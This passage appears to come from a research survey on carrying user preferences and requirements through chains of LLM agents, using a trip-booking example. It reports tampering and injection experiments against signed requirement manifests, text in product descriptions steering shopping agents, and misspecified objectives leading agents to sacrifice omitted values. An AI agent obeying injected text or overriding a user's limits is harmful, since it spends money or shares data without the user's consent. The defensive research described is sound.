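All six models scored 15 to 21 percentage points lower with the full profile than with only the relevant part. In one case, an agent looking for blue cheese correctly applied the user's preference for European cheese, but also sorted the products in the user's usual order, which changed which product came first and led to the wrong answer.

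However, for the last column, someone who knew the answer chose what to include. An orchestrator would have to choose for itself and would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a wrong choice is as bad as providing no profile, which is plausible because Gemini-3-Pro did no better with another user's history than with none. The orchestrator would then have to choose correctly about 81% of the time for a short profile to beat the full one with Gemini-3-Pro. With Qwen-3-VL-32B, a weaker model, it would have to choose correctly only about 53% of the time, so weaker subagents gain more from an imperfect selection.

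The reconstructed profiles show that a summary can sound right but be of little use. GPT-5 wrote them from records of each user's past sessions, and they covered about half of the true preferences. One describes a vegan cyclist who likes Korean products and relies on "practical on-page cues (like breadcrumbs and Add to Cart buttons)". The breadcrumbs probably would not have decided any tasks, but the profile leaves out the phone model, home county and favourite forum, which would have decided several. All three appear in what seems to be the same user's full profile.

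AdaptArena tests a single agent, so it has no handoffs. The user preferences it includes are also mostly facts or fixed choices. The agent has to find the right preference and apply it, but never has to judge how much the user would give up for it.

### What happens to wishes left off the list

If a good summary is selective, the subagent will act without knowing some of what the user wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this can end very badly when the agent optimises hard enough. Their argument rests on seven premises:

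1. The person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
2. The agent's objective mentions only some of these attributes.
3. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute far enough means lowering another.
4. The agent pushes its objective as high as it will go and gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out.
5. At least one of the omitted attributes can fall very low.
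6. Pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns from every attribute, along with some technical conditions, are enough to guarantee this.
7. Nobody corrects the objective along the way.

The first four premises imply that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher.

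Suppose a traveller has 12 units of money to divide between speed, comfort and flexibility, and the value they get from each is the square root of what they spend on it. An even split gives them a total value of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. An agent whose objective includes only speed and comfort will move all the money to those two, 6 units each. Its score rises from 4 to about 4.9, while the traveller's total falls from 6 to about 4.9.

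The loss is modest here because spending on flexibility can't go below zero. The paper's main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. If premise 6 holds, then for any level of harm, there is a minimum value for the attribute low enough that the agent will eventually do at least that much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without premise 6 such harm is not guaranteed for every incomplete objective.

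The first three premises apply fairly well to the booking subagent, since its brief is incomplete and the ticket and the hotel share one budget. The fourth mostly doesn't apply, because the subagent compares some tickets, picks one and stops, and a language model gives some weight to things its brief leaves out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that human agents fill the gaps in a contract with their community's sense of what is wrong, and argues that AI systems need the same ability. Language models have part of this ability, but Chen's compaction tests suggest that it wouldn't extend to an arbitrary limit such as the $900.

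Whether the fifth premise is true depends on the subagent's tools. A subagent that can only put tickets on hold can't do much harm to what the user cares about, but one with a payment card and email access can. The seventh premise is false if the assistant reviews the work and revises the brief.

The theorem therefore doesn't predict disaster from an ordinary booking, but a milder version of the problem could still occur. A subagent told to find "the cheapest ticket" among thousands of fares might choose a 5 a.m. departure with two changes and no refund, because the brief mentioned only price. Asking for "a suitable ticket under $520" gives it less reason to sacrifice everything else for a lower price. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works that propose limiting how hard a system optimises.

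Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. One is to have the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged, which might be written in a brief as "don't change anything else about the trip". They admit that this is hard to implement when nobody can list all the attributes the agent should leave alone.

The other remedy is to keep updating the objective so that it always contains whichever attribute currently benefits the person most per unit of resource spent on it. If the agent doesn't waste resources and moves in small enough steps, each step then makes the person better off. In the square-root example, the objective should contain whatever has received the least money so far. In the trip example, a brief written on Monday may list the wrong wishes by Wednesday.

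This is close to the valuation in the table, but the agent in the theorem neglects everything it isn't told about, which is the same as setting every chance of a wrong guess to 1. Approval would then be worth 100, the spending limit 40, the disclosure rule 20 and the rail preference 18. The spending limit rises above the disclosure rule because the subagent would no longer choose a cheap ticket without being told to.

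### Stating what the user would trade

A list of conditions is a poor way to express a soft preference. Someone who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might happily accept a 3.5 at half the price, but an agent that treats the rating as a filter will exclude it. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a specification include an exception, such as "at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals average under $30". They then gave the specification to a planner that had access to the options but not to the user, and checked whether a simulated user would accept the resulting plan.

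On 88 travel tasks, a planner running on Gemini 3.6 Flash produced an acceptable plan 12% of the time when given the user's original conditions, 8% when given no conditions, and 55% when given the original conditions and one correct exception. A second planner, running on GPT-6 Luna, improved from 14% to 47%. The test included only tasks in which such an exception existed and was worth finding, so most requests would gain less. The simulated user seems realistic on this point. In a study with 20 people, most participants agreed with it in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they were evenly split in the other.

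Agents rarely discovered these exceptions. Of 14 agent systems that could question the user before writing the specification, none included a meaningful trade-off in more than 39% of its final specifications. They spent most of their effort asking about preferences and checking plans on their own. With the same model and ten units of feedback, asking questions led to an acceptable plan in 22% of tasks, while showing the user one plan at a time from outside the current conditions did so in 35%.

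Users may be unable to answer a question about a preference they haven't formed yet. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) distinguishes preferences that users can state in advance from those they form while looking at options, and recommends delegating fully only when the preferences are explicit, the result is easy to check and little is at stake. In the trip example, the user hasn't said how much extra they would pay to go by rail. The assistant could show them a $212 train and a $140 flight that is two hours faster, and learn more from their choice than from asking how much they like trains. It has to do this before it writes the brief, because the booking subagent can't ask the user.

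The brief should keep the exception already in the rail preference, the three-hour limit. Some other trade-offs involve more than one booking. Zhang and colleagues tested one trade-off at a time within one category of option, and they note that real requests may involve choosing a cheaper hotel to pay for a better flight. If separate subagents book the hotel and the transport, neither can make that trade unless the assistant has worked it out for them.

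### Purposes and examples

Instead of listing wishes, a brief can explain what the user is trying to achieve. Sumers and colleagues compared two kinds of message in a simple game about picking mushrooms. An *instruction* tells the listener which mushroom to pick. A *description* gives the value of a feature, such as "blue ones are worth −2". If the listener will make *H* choices after hearing the message, the speaker should maximise

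(1/*H*) × (value for the present choice) + (1 − 1/*H*) × (average value for future choices)

Instructions worked best when the listener would make only one or a few choices, with the speaker watching. Descriptions worked better when the listener had to make many choices alone, because an instruction doesn't help if the mushroom it names isn't there. For the booking subagent, "hold the 14:05" is the better message if the 14:05 is still available. If it may have sold out, the subagent needs to know why it was a good choice.

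The model underestimates how much an instruction can convey, because its literal listener picks at random when the named mushroom is missing. A real subagent would probably try the 14:35 rather than choose at random.

Including the reason for a preference can also help a subagent judge options nobody anticipated. A subagent that knows the user likes trains because they can work on board can avoid a train with no seats available. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) found in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* that reasons also affect how much influence a message has. Chains of three agents judged whether Taiwanese officials should face recall, on a scale from −1 to +1. The first agent also read comments that pushed it towards recall. When it passed on its rating, confidence and reasons, the later agents gave ratings that were on average 0.097 higher than they would have given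 from the evidence alone. The difference was 0.067 when it passed on only its reasons, and 0.021 when it passed on only its rating and confidence.

In that setting, discounting a bare number is useful because the comments were an attempt at manipulation. If a subagent discounted "rail: 7 out of 10", it would be replacing the user's wishes with its own idea of a good trip. The comparison is only a rough one, because these agents were asked for their own judgement, whereas a subagent has good reason to defer to the user on the user's own tastes. The written reasons may also have repeated the verdict in words.

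A purpose can give away a secret, however, as the reason for leaving after noon would.

The third option is to pass on examples of past choices. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared people who taught by demonstration with people who taught by chat. Demonstrations were robust but unspecific. Language was more precise but left gaps, as many chat teachers quickly named the most valuable objects but mentioned the worthless ones late or never. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), artificial agents that learned from demonstrations failed when they had too little data. A user's four or five past hotel bookings may also be too little.

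AdaptArena suggests that agents are also bad at inferring preferences from examples. In one of its tests, the system retrieved two of the user's past sessions and inferred a preference from them. It found a relevant session 72% of the time, but the agents' behaviour matched the right preference in only 23% to 30% of tasks. Two people who read 60 of the sessions identified the preference 86% of the time on average, so the sessions usually contained enough information to infer it.

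The result is different when a model has enough examples and is trained to use them. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how individuals would rate things such as political opinions, offensive comments and moral dilemmas. They gave a model a person's earlier ratings, a profile that another model had written from those ratings, or demographic details. They measured the usable information in each by how much it reduced the model's prediction error on new ratings, compared with knowing nothing about the person.

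The earlier ratings were the most informative. The written profiles kept over 70% of the ratings' usable information in all four of the large datasets, and were more informative than demographics everywhere except in a survey of political opinions. In two of the datasets, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as individual profiles, which suggests that much of the information in the individual profiles was about a person's general type. A wish that few others share would be harder to convey by describing someone's type.

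The 70% figure applies to ratings and to a model the researchers had trained to use such profiles, so it doesn't mean that a booking subagent given a written profile would choose correctly 70% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that several values can explain the same ratings, and that the profile writer may pick one arbitrarily. For example, a profile writer that summarizes the quiet hotel bookings as "sensitive to noise" is guessing, and the agent that reads the profile can't see the bookings.

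Coarse summaries can be enough for some tasks. In *Puda*, Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026) gave a travel-planning system different amounts of information about 20 fictional people and had a model score the suggested destinations out of 5. The average score was 3.30 with basic account details like age and address. Adding interests from a fixed list of categories raised it to 4.20, and adding a detailed browsing history instead raised it to 4.32. The categories worked nearly as well as the history and revealed much less, since keywords taken from the history could include medical conditions. The scores are only a rough guide, because the model's ratings correlated moderately with those of human judges (about 0.5). Coarse summaries may also be less adequate for tasks like buying a ticket, where mistakes matter more than they do in suggesting a destination.

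For a single booking, the assistant can combine these forms. If it has asked the user why they like trains and how they measure the three hours, it might write:

> Hold one train ticket to the event, leaving after noon on Thursday. Do not buy it until the user has approved it, and send me the price so I can ask. Tickets may cost at most $520. The user prefers the train because they can work on it, but would rather fly if the train takes over three hours longer door to door.

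### Soft preferences across several agents

No published experiment appears to follow a soft preference through several agents and check how much weight it keeps after each handoff. The test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only one handoff, from the specification to the planner. Hsu and colleagues followed a graded attitude through three agents, but it was an agent's own judgement, not a user's wish. Puda's travel planner has several agents, but Maeda and colleagues scored only the final plan. The blocker experiment by Sun and colleagues includes the handoffs but tests only binding requirements.

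General tests of delegation don't fill the gap. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored eight models on 166 office tasks. It measured whether the orchestrator delegated at the right times and to the right kinds of subagent, and how this affected success, speed and cost. It did not separately measure whether subagents respected what the user would have preferred. Developers are nonetheless building multi-agent systems that act on a user's preferences. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) includes a travel planner made of several cooperating agents among its examples.

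It is therefore unknown whether "I'd probably rather take the train" usually reaches a booking subagent as an order, as a mild liking or not at all. The simulated users built by Zhang and colleagues could help answer this, because the researchers know exactly which trades each user would accept. The researchers could put one of these users at the start of a chain, raise the train fare step by step, and see whether the last agent switches to the plane at the same price as the user would.

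## Carrying requirements as checked and signed records

A preference summary is ordinary text, so the user depends on every agent in the chain to keep it, follow it and pass it on unchanged. Some researchers and standards bodies want ordinary software to do part of that work. Their designs offer up to three properties. Each requirement can be explicit, with its own entry in a record rather than a mention in a paragraph. Code can check the final decision against those entries before the system acts. The record can also be tamper-evident, so the receiver can detect any change made between agents.

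A system can store requirements in separate fields, check them with code, or protect them from changes without doing the other two. If a brief has a separate field for the $900 budget but no code compares the trip's total with it, the booking subagent can still overspend. If code compares them but another agent has already changed the budget to $1,900, the code will approve a $1,500 trip. Protecting the record from changes doesn't help if the subagent that receives it ignores it.

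Records usually rely on a digital signature to reveal tampering. A signature is a short piece of data that software computes from the record and a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record, because changing a single character makes the check fail.

### How a requirement manifest works

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, built and tested a system with all three properties. It uses a *requirement manifest*, a list of the user's requirements in a form that code can check. Only the orchestrator reads the user's request. Two subagents each propose part of the decision, and another agent, the merger, combines their proposals. A request goes through eight steps:

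1. **Quote.** The orchestrator copies each mandatory requirement word for word from the request.
2. **Condition.** Next to each quote, it writes a condition (a *predicate*) that code can evaluate as true or false. Conditions can compare whole numbers, add them up and combine the results with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".
3. **Filter.** Code deletes any item whose quote does not appear in the request, which removes requirements the model made up. It also deletes any item whose condition it can't evaluate.
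4. **Signature.** Code adds an identifier for the task and signs the manifest.
5. **Check on receipt.** Code tests the signature when the manifest arrives. If the test fails, the system stops before any subagent starts work.
6. **Check of the decision.** Code evaluates every condition against the merger's decision.
7. **One repair.** If the decision breaks a condition, the merger sees which one and gets a second try.
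8. **Refusal.** If the second decision also breaks a condition, the system does nothing.

Models write the quotes, the conditions and the decision. Ordinary code does all the filtering, signing and checking, and no model ever has access to the signing key.

### The trip as a manifest

Suppose the user's request for the trip includes the three sentences below. An orchestrator could turn each into a manifest item.

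| Quote | Condition |
|---|---|
| "Don't spend more than $900 on the whole trip." | train_price + hotel_price ≤ 900 |
| "Hold the tickets, but don't buy them until I've approved them." | If tickets_bought = 1, then user_approved = 1 |
| "I'd rather go by train, unless it adds more than three hours." | If extra_minutes_by_rail ≤ 180, then travel_by_rail = 1 |

The spending limit suits this format because the merged decision contains both prices. But the condition covers only the costs that someone named. If the tickets are $450 and the hotel is $380, the total is $830 and the decision passes, even if the hotel charges another $90 at the desk and the user pays $920.

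The approval rule is also easy to write as a condition, but the check only works if agents can't set user_approved themselves. In the experiment, agents proposed the value of every setting. An agent that could set user_approved to 1 could pass the check without asking the user, so the value has to come from software that records the user's answer about that particular ticket. The booking subagent must also be unable to pay on its own. Otherwise it could buy the ticket before the merged decision is checked.

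The rail preference is harder to encode. The format accepts the condition in the table, but that condition turns a soft preference into a constraint. If the train costs $400 more than the flight and takes two hours longer, the user might well choose to fly, but code would reject the flight. The orchestrator can instead write the preference in ordinary words in the manifest's separate preference list. The signature covers that list, but no code checks the decision against it. The orchestrator must therefore either make the preference too strong or send it on unchecked. It can't add an exception to the condition, such as for trains that cost over $150 more, because the user hasn't said how much extra they would pay.

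The other two wishes also fit poorly. To include the disclosure rule, the orchestrator would have to quote the sentence about the medical appointment in a record that every later agent reads. The user never mentioned quiet hotels, so an item about them would have no sentence to quote, and the filter would delete it.

### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues generated 48 small office tasks, such as deciding what computer access to give someone. Each task had three settings to choose, two mandatory requirements, some preferences, and several irrelevant sentences, including a withdrawn rule that looked like a requirement. One requirement always involved both subagents' work and conflicted with the preferences, so a system that lost this requirement would break it by satisfying the preferences as fully as possible. This design makes failures more common than they would be in ordinary office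 work.

The researchers compared several kinds of handoff with and without attacks. In some attacks, an intermediary altered the requirement between agents, and in others, a later agent read false information about it. The researchers counted a decision as unsafe if it broke at least one of the user's requirements and the system carried it out. The table shows results for three small open-weight models, from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google.

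| Outcome | Handoff | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, no attack | Structured list | 56.2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Unsafe, no attack | Signed manifest | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Unsafe, requirement altered in transit | Structured list | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Unsafe, requirement altered in transit | Unsigned manifest | 79.2% | 50.0% | 91.7% |
| Unsafe, requirement altered in transit | Signed manifest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
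| Correct decision carried out, no attack | Structured list | 43.8% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Correct decision carried out, no attack | Signed manifest | 43.8% | 63.9% | 77.8% |

With Qwen3-8B, the average rate of unsafe decisions across three kinds of attack fell from 69.4% with the structured list to 9.0% with the signed manifest. The unsigned manifest averaged about 35%, so checking the decision accounts for a little over half of the improvement and signing for the rest. All of the benefit from signing came from cases where an intermediary altered the requirement. The design guarantees no unsafe decisions in those cases, because any change breaks the signature and the system refuses to continue. It therefore did nothing useful in those runs either.

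Listing the requirements made little difference by itself. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B made unsafe decisions in 62.5% of runs with a free-text handoff and 56.2% with a structured list. When another model compressed the handoff on the way, unsafe decisions rose to 75.0% with free text but stayed at 56.2% with the list.

Checking helped Qwen3-8B only by stopping bad decisions. The model carried out a correct decision in 43.8% of ordinary runs with either the structured list or the signed manifest. The manifest turned most of the unsafe decisions into refusals, which made up 39.6% of ordinary runs. For the trip, a refusal is much better than an unwanted purchase, but users would probably start booking trips themselves if their assistant refused two in five.

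A model can also do the checking, but code did it better. The researchers gave a second model the same manifests and decisions that the code had checked, without letting it affect the outcome. Among 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code caught 78.7% and the model 59.0%. The model also raised many more false alarms, although that comparison included only 28 correct decisions. When an intermediary had altered the requirement, a model checker that could stop gpt-oss-20b's decisions left the rate of unsafe decisions unchanged at 83.3%, presumably because it was comparing each decision with the altered version.

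The results for the other two models are less favourable to manifests. When nobody interfered, both were already reliable with a structured list, with gpt-oss-20b making unsafe decisions in 1 of 36 runs and gemma-4-12b in 3. With a signed manifest, those counts rose to 4 and 6. The increases could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign of a benefit. Both models also completed fewer tasks correctly with the manifest. In 8 of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest, in three cases because of a formatting quirk that the researchers' software didn't handle.

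A small test of GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model from OpenAI, had similar results. Without an attack, it broke no requirements in 12 tasks with a structured list and broke one with a signed manifest. The researchers did not test a flagship model. For models that rarely lose a requirement in tasks this small, the reason to use a signed manifest is the risk of tampering. That risk is probably higher when several companies' agents handle a trip than when one product does.

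### Errors made before signing

The signature and the check of the decision both depend on the manifest being correct. Suppose the orchestrator copies "Don't spend more than $900" accurately but writes the condition as a total of at most 9,000. The filter keeps the item because the quote is genuine. Code signs the manifest, the signature passes the test on receipt, and code then approves a $5,000 trip. The signature proves only that nobody has changed the manifest since the orchestrator wrote it.

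If the manifest is right and arrives intact, the system can only refuse or carry out a decision that meets every requirement. Any unsafe decision must therefore come from an error in the manifest. Chen and colleagues tested this with an *oracle manifest* built from the correct answers. They ran the test only on Qwen3-8B, and its unsafe decisions fell to zero under every condition.

That zero follows almost entirely from the design. The rise in correct decisions in ordinary runs, from 43.8% to 60.4%, is more informative because it means the orchestrator's errors had also kept some of the user's tasks from being completed. In the other 39.6% of runs, the system refused even with a perfect manifest, because the merger failed to find an acceptable decision in two tries.

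Qwen3-8B's own manifests contained about 85% of the requirements, but of the 139 items that passed the filter in ordinary runs, 54 were preferences that the orchestrator had recorded as mandatory. The filter couldn't catch them because the user had written those sentences. An orchestrator would make the same mistake if it turned "I'd rather go by train" into a condition. This was the model's main error, and it leads mostly to needless refusals. The other two models rarely made it, and more often missed a requirement or wrote the wrong condition for it.

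The researchers then added one misleading line to the text that the orchestrator read before it wrote the manifest. Unsafe decisions with signed manifests rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In all of those unsafe runs, the manifest was already wrong when code signed it. An assistant planning a trip reads hotel pages and emails as well as the user's request, so it would be safer to build the manifest only from what the user wrote.

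Chen and colleagues propose further checks to run before signing. The most effective one searched the user's text for words of obligation, such as "must", and refused to sign if no valid item covered the sentence containing the word. When the researchers applied the checks to their recorded runs, no unsafe decisions remained in the runs with the misleading line. The checks also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b. These refusals blocked fewer useful results than the rates suggest. Of the 22 ordinary requests refused with Qwen3-8B, only 4 would have ended well, while 7 would have ended in an unsafe decision and 11 would have come to nothing. The researchers took some of the checks' word lists from the same attacks, so these results are a best case.

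Real users also don't write like the generated tasks. "I'd rather you didn't email the organisers" contains no word of obligation, so the proposed rules would record it as a preference unless the user confirmed that they meant it as a ban. Chen and colleagues recommend, but did not test, showing the user any mandatory item that permits an irreversible action and getting confirmation before signing. This check would easily catch a $9,000 limit, but users may be worse at noticing a requirement missing from the list.

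### Constraint State Governance

A manifest records the request at one point in time, but the user's requirements can change while the agents work. For example, the assistant may have to hold a ticket on Monday that the user approves on Tuesday. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* proposes a broader design called Constraint State Governance, in which software keeps the current rules and consults them before every critical action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider.

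Each rule becomes a signed token. It contains a condition, the area where the rule applies, its priority over other rules, an expiry time and a version number. Instead of the rule's original wording, it contains a *hash*, a short fingerprint that code computes from the text. The software also tracks each agent's authority, the remaining budgets, and labels on sensitive data. When an agent proposes a critical action, code works out what the action would do and tests five things:

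- whether the agent is working from the latest version of the rules
- whether the action falls within the authority the agent received
- whether any sensitive data would go somewhere it shouldn't
- whether the action meets the condition of every rule in force
- whether the agent has supplied any evidence the rules call for

The software then records the decision in a log where each entry depends on the one before, so that later edits show up.

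Several of these features would help with the trip. When the assistant pays $212 for the train, the remaining budget drops to $688, and code can check the hotel against that figure. When the user approves the ticket, the rules get a new version, and an agent with Monday's version can't act until it has the new one. The pinned lists described earlier had no step for removing outdated instructions. Because the token contains only a fingerprint of the text, the booking subagent wouldn't have to read about the medical appointment.

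The paper gives a guarantee that any critical action the system carries out has passed every check. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. Nobody can find two different texts with the same fingerprint.
2. Nobody can forge a signature.
3. Every critical action goes through the check.
4. Each rule's condition correctly judges the effects of an action.

The first two are standard for well-established cryptography. The third fails if a subagent can reach a payment page through a browser that the software doesn't control. The fourth requires code to recognise that clicking a particular button buys a ticket. The paper recommends that when code can't determine what an action will do, the system should ask a person, run the action in isolation or have the agent revise it.

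The guarantee also doesn't cover the conversion of users' instructions into rules, which is the step that caused the trouble in the manifest experiment. It applies to the rules as somebody encoded them, whether or not they match what the user meant. The paper lists this conversion as future research. It also acknowledges that "be careful with this data" differs in kind from an access rule, and that some instructions will have to stay as text or go to a person for review.

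The evidence so far comes from replaying 4,979 old records of agents at work from AgentLeak, a dataset about privacy leaks. The researchers applied a reduced version of the design to these records, which blocks forbidden information and logs each decision. Without any protection, 68.9% of the records contained a leak in the final answer, in messages between agents or in shared memory. Filtering only the final answer left that figure at 68.8%. Filtering all three reduced it to 5.7%.

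A filter on the assistant's reply to the user would therefore not stop a subagent from telling the hotel about the appointment. However, the agents in a replay can't react to blocked messages, so the figures don't show whether they would still have finished their work or found another way to pass on the information. The replay also didn't test the parts of the design that deal with delegated authority.

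### What existing standards carry

Requirement manifests and Constraint State Governance are research designs. The standards that agents from different companies use to communicate mostly carry information other than requirements. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) examined the AI products of 22 companies. Sixteen used MCP (the Model Context Protocol), which connects agents to tools and data. Five used A2A (Agent2Agent), the only agent-to-agent protocol that more than one company used.

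Google published A2A in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, its current home, reports support from more than 150 organisations. An agent that uses A2A publishes an *agent card*, which includes its identity, capabilities and skills, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. The card helps the assistant find a suitable travel agent, but it doesn't describe the user. Chen and colleagues point out that A2A lets an agent sign its card but has no fields for protecting the messages it sends. A travel company's agent could therefore prove who it is, then change the budget in the user's request before passing it to a hotel's agent. Encrypted connections wouldn't prevent this, because they protect a message only while it travels between two machines.

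Other proposals deal with authority. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, which extends the OAuth standard to agents. OAuth lets people give an app limited access to an online account without sharing their password. Kochar and colleagues note that such frameworks let users limit an agent's permissions and pass those limits down a chain of agents. HDP, a 2026 proposal for recording "human delegation provenance", has each agent sign its step in the chain, so that the record shows who delegated to whom. A company could use such records to confirm that a booking request traces back to a real person who allowed it. But Chen and colleagues distinguish designs like these, which sign the scope of an agent's authority, from their own, which signs the requirements of the task. The booking subagent might have valid permission to buy train tickets without having been told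 that the user wants to approve this one.

#### Payment mandates

AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, comes closer to recording what the user wants, at least for purchases. It uses signed records called mandates. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. A *closed* mandate authorises one specific purchase. An *open* mandate sets limits within which the agent may complete a purchase while the user is away.

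The closed form suits the user's approval rule. The agent assembles the purchase, and separate software with no language model shows it to the user and collects their signature. The merchant must have the signed mandate before it completes the sale. Even if a booking subagent has lost the instruction to wait, it can't buy a ticket from a merchant that follows the protocol until the user signs. The briefs and summaries in earlier sections didn't offer this protection because they relied on the subagent to act on what it read. However, AP2 applies only to purchases, so it wouldn't stop an agent from sending an email the user wanted to see first.

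An open mandate can carry a spending limit. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines constraints on the payment amount, the total budget across repeated payments, the merchants the agent may use, the payment date and the items it may buy. The assistant could split the $900 into one mandate for up to $520 of tickets and another for up to $380 for the hotel. The merchant and the payment companies check these limits with ordinary code. The agent must show each of them only the parts of the mandate needed for its check. A requirement manifest full of quotes can't be disclosed selectively in this way.

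Even the mandate loses the user's preference for rail, because it lists acceptable items but can't rank them. If the list includes both a train and a flight, either purchase is valid. If the assistant leaves the flight out, the preference becomes a ban on flying. AP2 lets others define new kinds of constraint and how to evaluate them, so somebody could add a rule about how much more the user would pay for the train. The merchant would still only check whether the purchase is permitted, not whether it is the one the user would have liked best.

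AP2 also leaves out the two steps where the earlier experiments found most of the losses. How an agent works out what the user wants is "outside of the scope of this specification", and so is passing mandates from one shopping agent to another. So if the assistant hands the job to a travel subagent, which hands it to a booking subagent, AP2 doesn't define how the mandate gets from one to the next.

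It does try to catch misunderstandings before the user signs. When the user will be away, the agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user must confirm it. Chen and colleagues recommended this confirmation step but didn't test it. The step can't catch everything that happens afterwards. They cite other research in which text in product descriptions steered shopping agents towards purchases the user hadn't intended, all with valid signatures.

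These rules will probably change after version 0.2. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, which will continue the work.

#### Privacy preferences

Kochar and colleagues found no fields for privacy preferences in the existing agent protocols. To show that agents could still carry them, they built eight prototypes that put the preferences in a general-purpose field for extra data, which A2A and MCP already have. In a travel-planning prototype, the orchestrator attaches the preference to every message and tool call, so any agent that receives the user's data also receives the limits on its use. The user gets the same itinerary, but the system no longer saves the trip to their profile.

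Another prototype handles a task much like the trip. An agent arranging a weekend away can look up flights and reserve a room, but it can also buy a nonrefundable ticket and share the user's passport details. For each type of action, the user decides whether the agent may go ahead or must ask first. If the user has given no instruction, the agent must ask, and if the user isn't available, it declines to act. Under the platform's own default settings, four of the six actions ran without the user's approval.

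With settings like these, the user could let the assistant hold tickets but not buy them, and the rule would apply even if no brief mentioned it. The prototypes show that this is possible, but they don't measure how often agents would comply. In one, an agent collects product reviews from eight publishers. Publishers that honour the preference stop recording the agent's visits, but the company running the AI model keeps almost the same log as before. A receiver can read a preference in a message and still ignore it, and the user often has no way to find out.

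These settings are also permissions. They determine whether an agent may share data or take an action, and the agent either complies or doesn't. A field of the same kind can hold any text, including "I'd rather go by train", but the receiving agent would have to interpret that sentence as it would a brief. The permitted-audience lists in *Facts Without Rules* had a similar limit, because code could apply them but somebody still had to fill them in correctly.

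### When code can't judge the result

Designs that check outcomes work only for tasks whose results can be verified. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework in which an agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective or would take too many resources to verify, the agent should keep splitting the task until each part can be verified. The paper calls this *contract-first decomposition*.

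In longer chains, their framework has each agent pass on only the permissions needed for the work it delegates. If the travel subagent starts a booking subagent, it monitors the booking subagent's work and sends the assistant a signed report. The assistant then relies on the travel subagent's ability to judge that work, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify how the travel subagent monitors. If the travel subagent never received the $900 limit, its signed report could accurately describe a booking that exceeded the limit.

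Contract-first decomposition works well for part of planning the trip. The assistant can ask one subagent for every train that leaves after noon on Thursday and another for every flight, and code can check the times and prices in both lists. But somebody still has to choose between a $212 train and a $140 flight that is two hours faster, and that choice remains a matter of taste even if it is split further.

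Tomašev and colleagues recognise that some tasks are like this. For highly subjective tasks, such as designing a logo, they expect a person to specify their preferences and give feedback over several rounds. Buying a train ticket rarely needs several rounds, but the same approach suggests a sensible division of work. Subagents can gather the options, and code can remove any that break a constraint. The assistant is the only agent that has heard what the user said about trains, so it can then make the choice itself or ask the user to pick between the last two options.

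## Going back to the user's own words

Briefs, summaries and signed manifests all depend on an agent having written down the user's wishes correctly. A system can reduce that dependence by letting a later agent, or a separate checker, consult the original request. There are four ways to do this:

- copy the whole conversation into the subagent's context, as a fork does
- pass the conversation by reference, so that the subagent can search it without reading all of it
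- check each action against the original request before the action takes effect
- ask the user

Copying the whole conversation would give the booking subagent the $900 limit, but also two hours of search results and the medical appointment. A reference to the conversation helps only if the subagent uses it to look something up. A checker can stop an early purchase but can't pick a better train. The user can settle any question, but only if an agent asks.

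### Copying outdated conclusions

Copying the full history is attractive because no agent has to decide what to leave out. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared it with two alternatives on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Subagents that received only an instruction lacked details from earlier steps, while full copies often included irrelevant material. Subagents did best when the orchestrator selected the relevant history for them. However, GAIA questions have factual answers, so the comparison measured how well agents completed tasks, not how well they respected a user's preferences.

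A long conversation also contains conclusions that an agent later corrected. For example, an assistant might note that flying is cheapest, then find a baggage fee and note that the train is cheaper. A fork inherits both notes. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested whether outdated notes mislead a subagent. In one of their tasks, the subagent reads a list of purchases and says which category has the highest total, which it can work out from the list alone. They added a note with the correct answer and, in some runs, up to 32 copies of a note that had been correct before the last few purchases. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would score 25%. The last column comes from a separate sample.

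| Model | List only | With correct note | With correct note and 32 outdated notes | With 32 outdated notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 82% | 53% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% | 1% |
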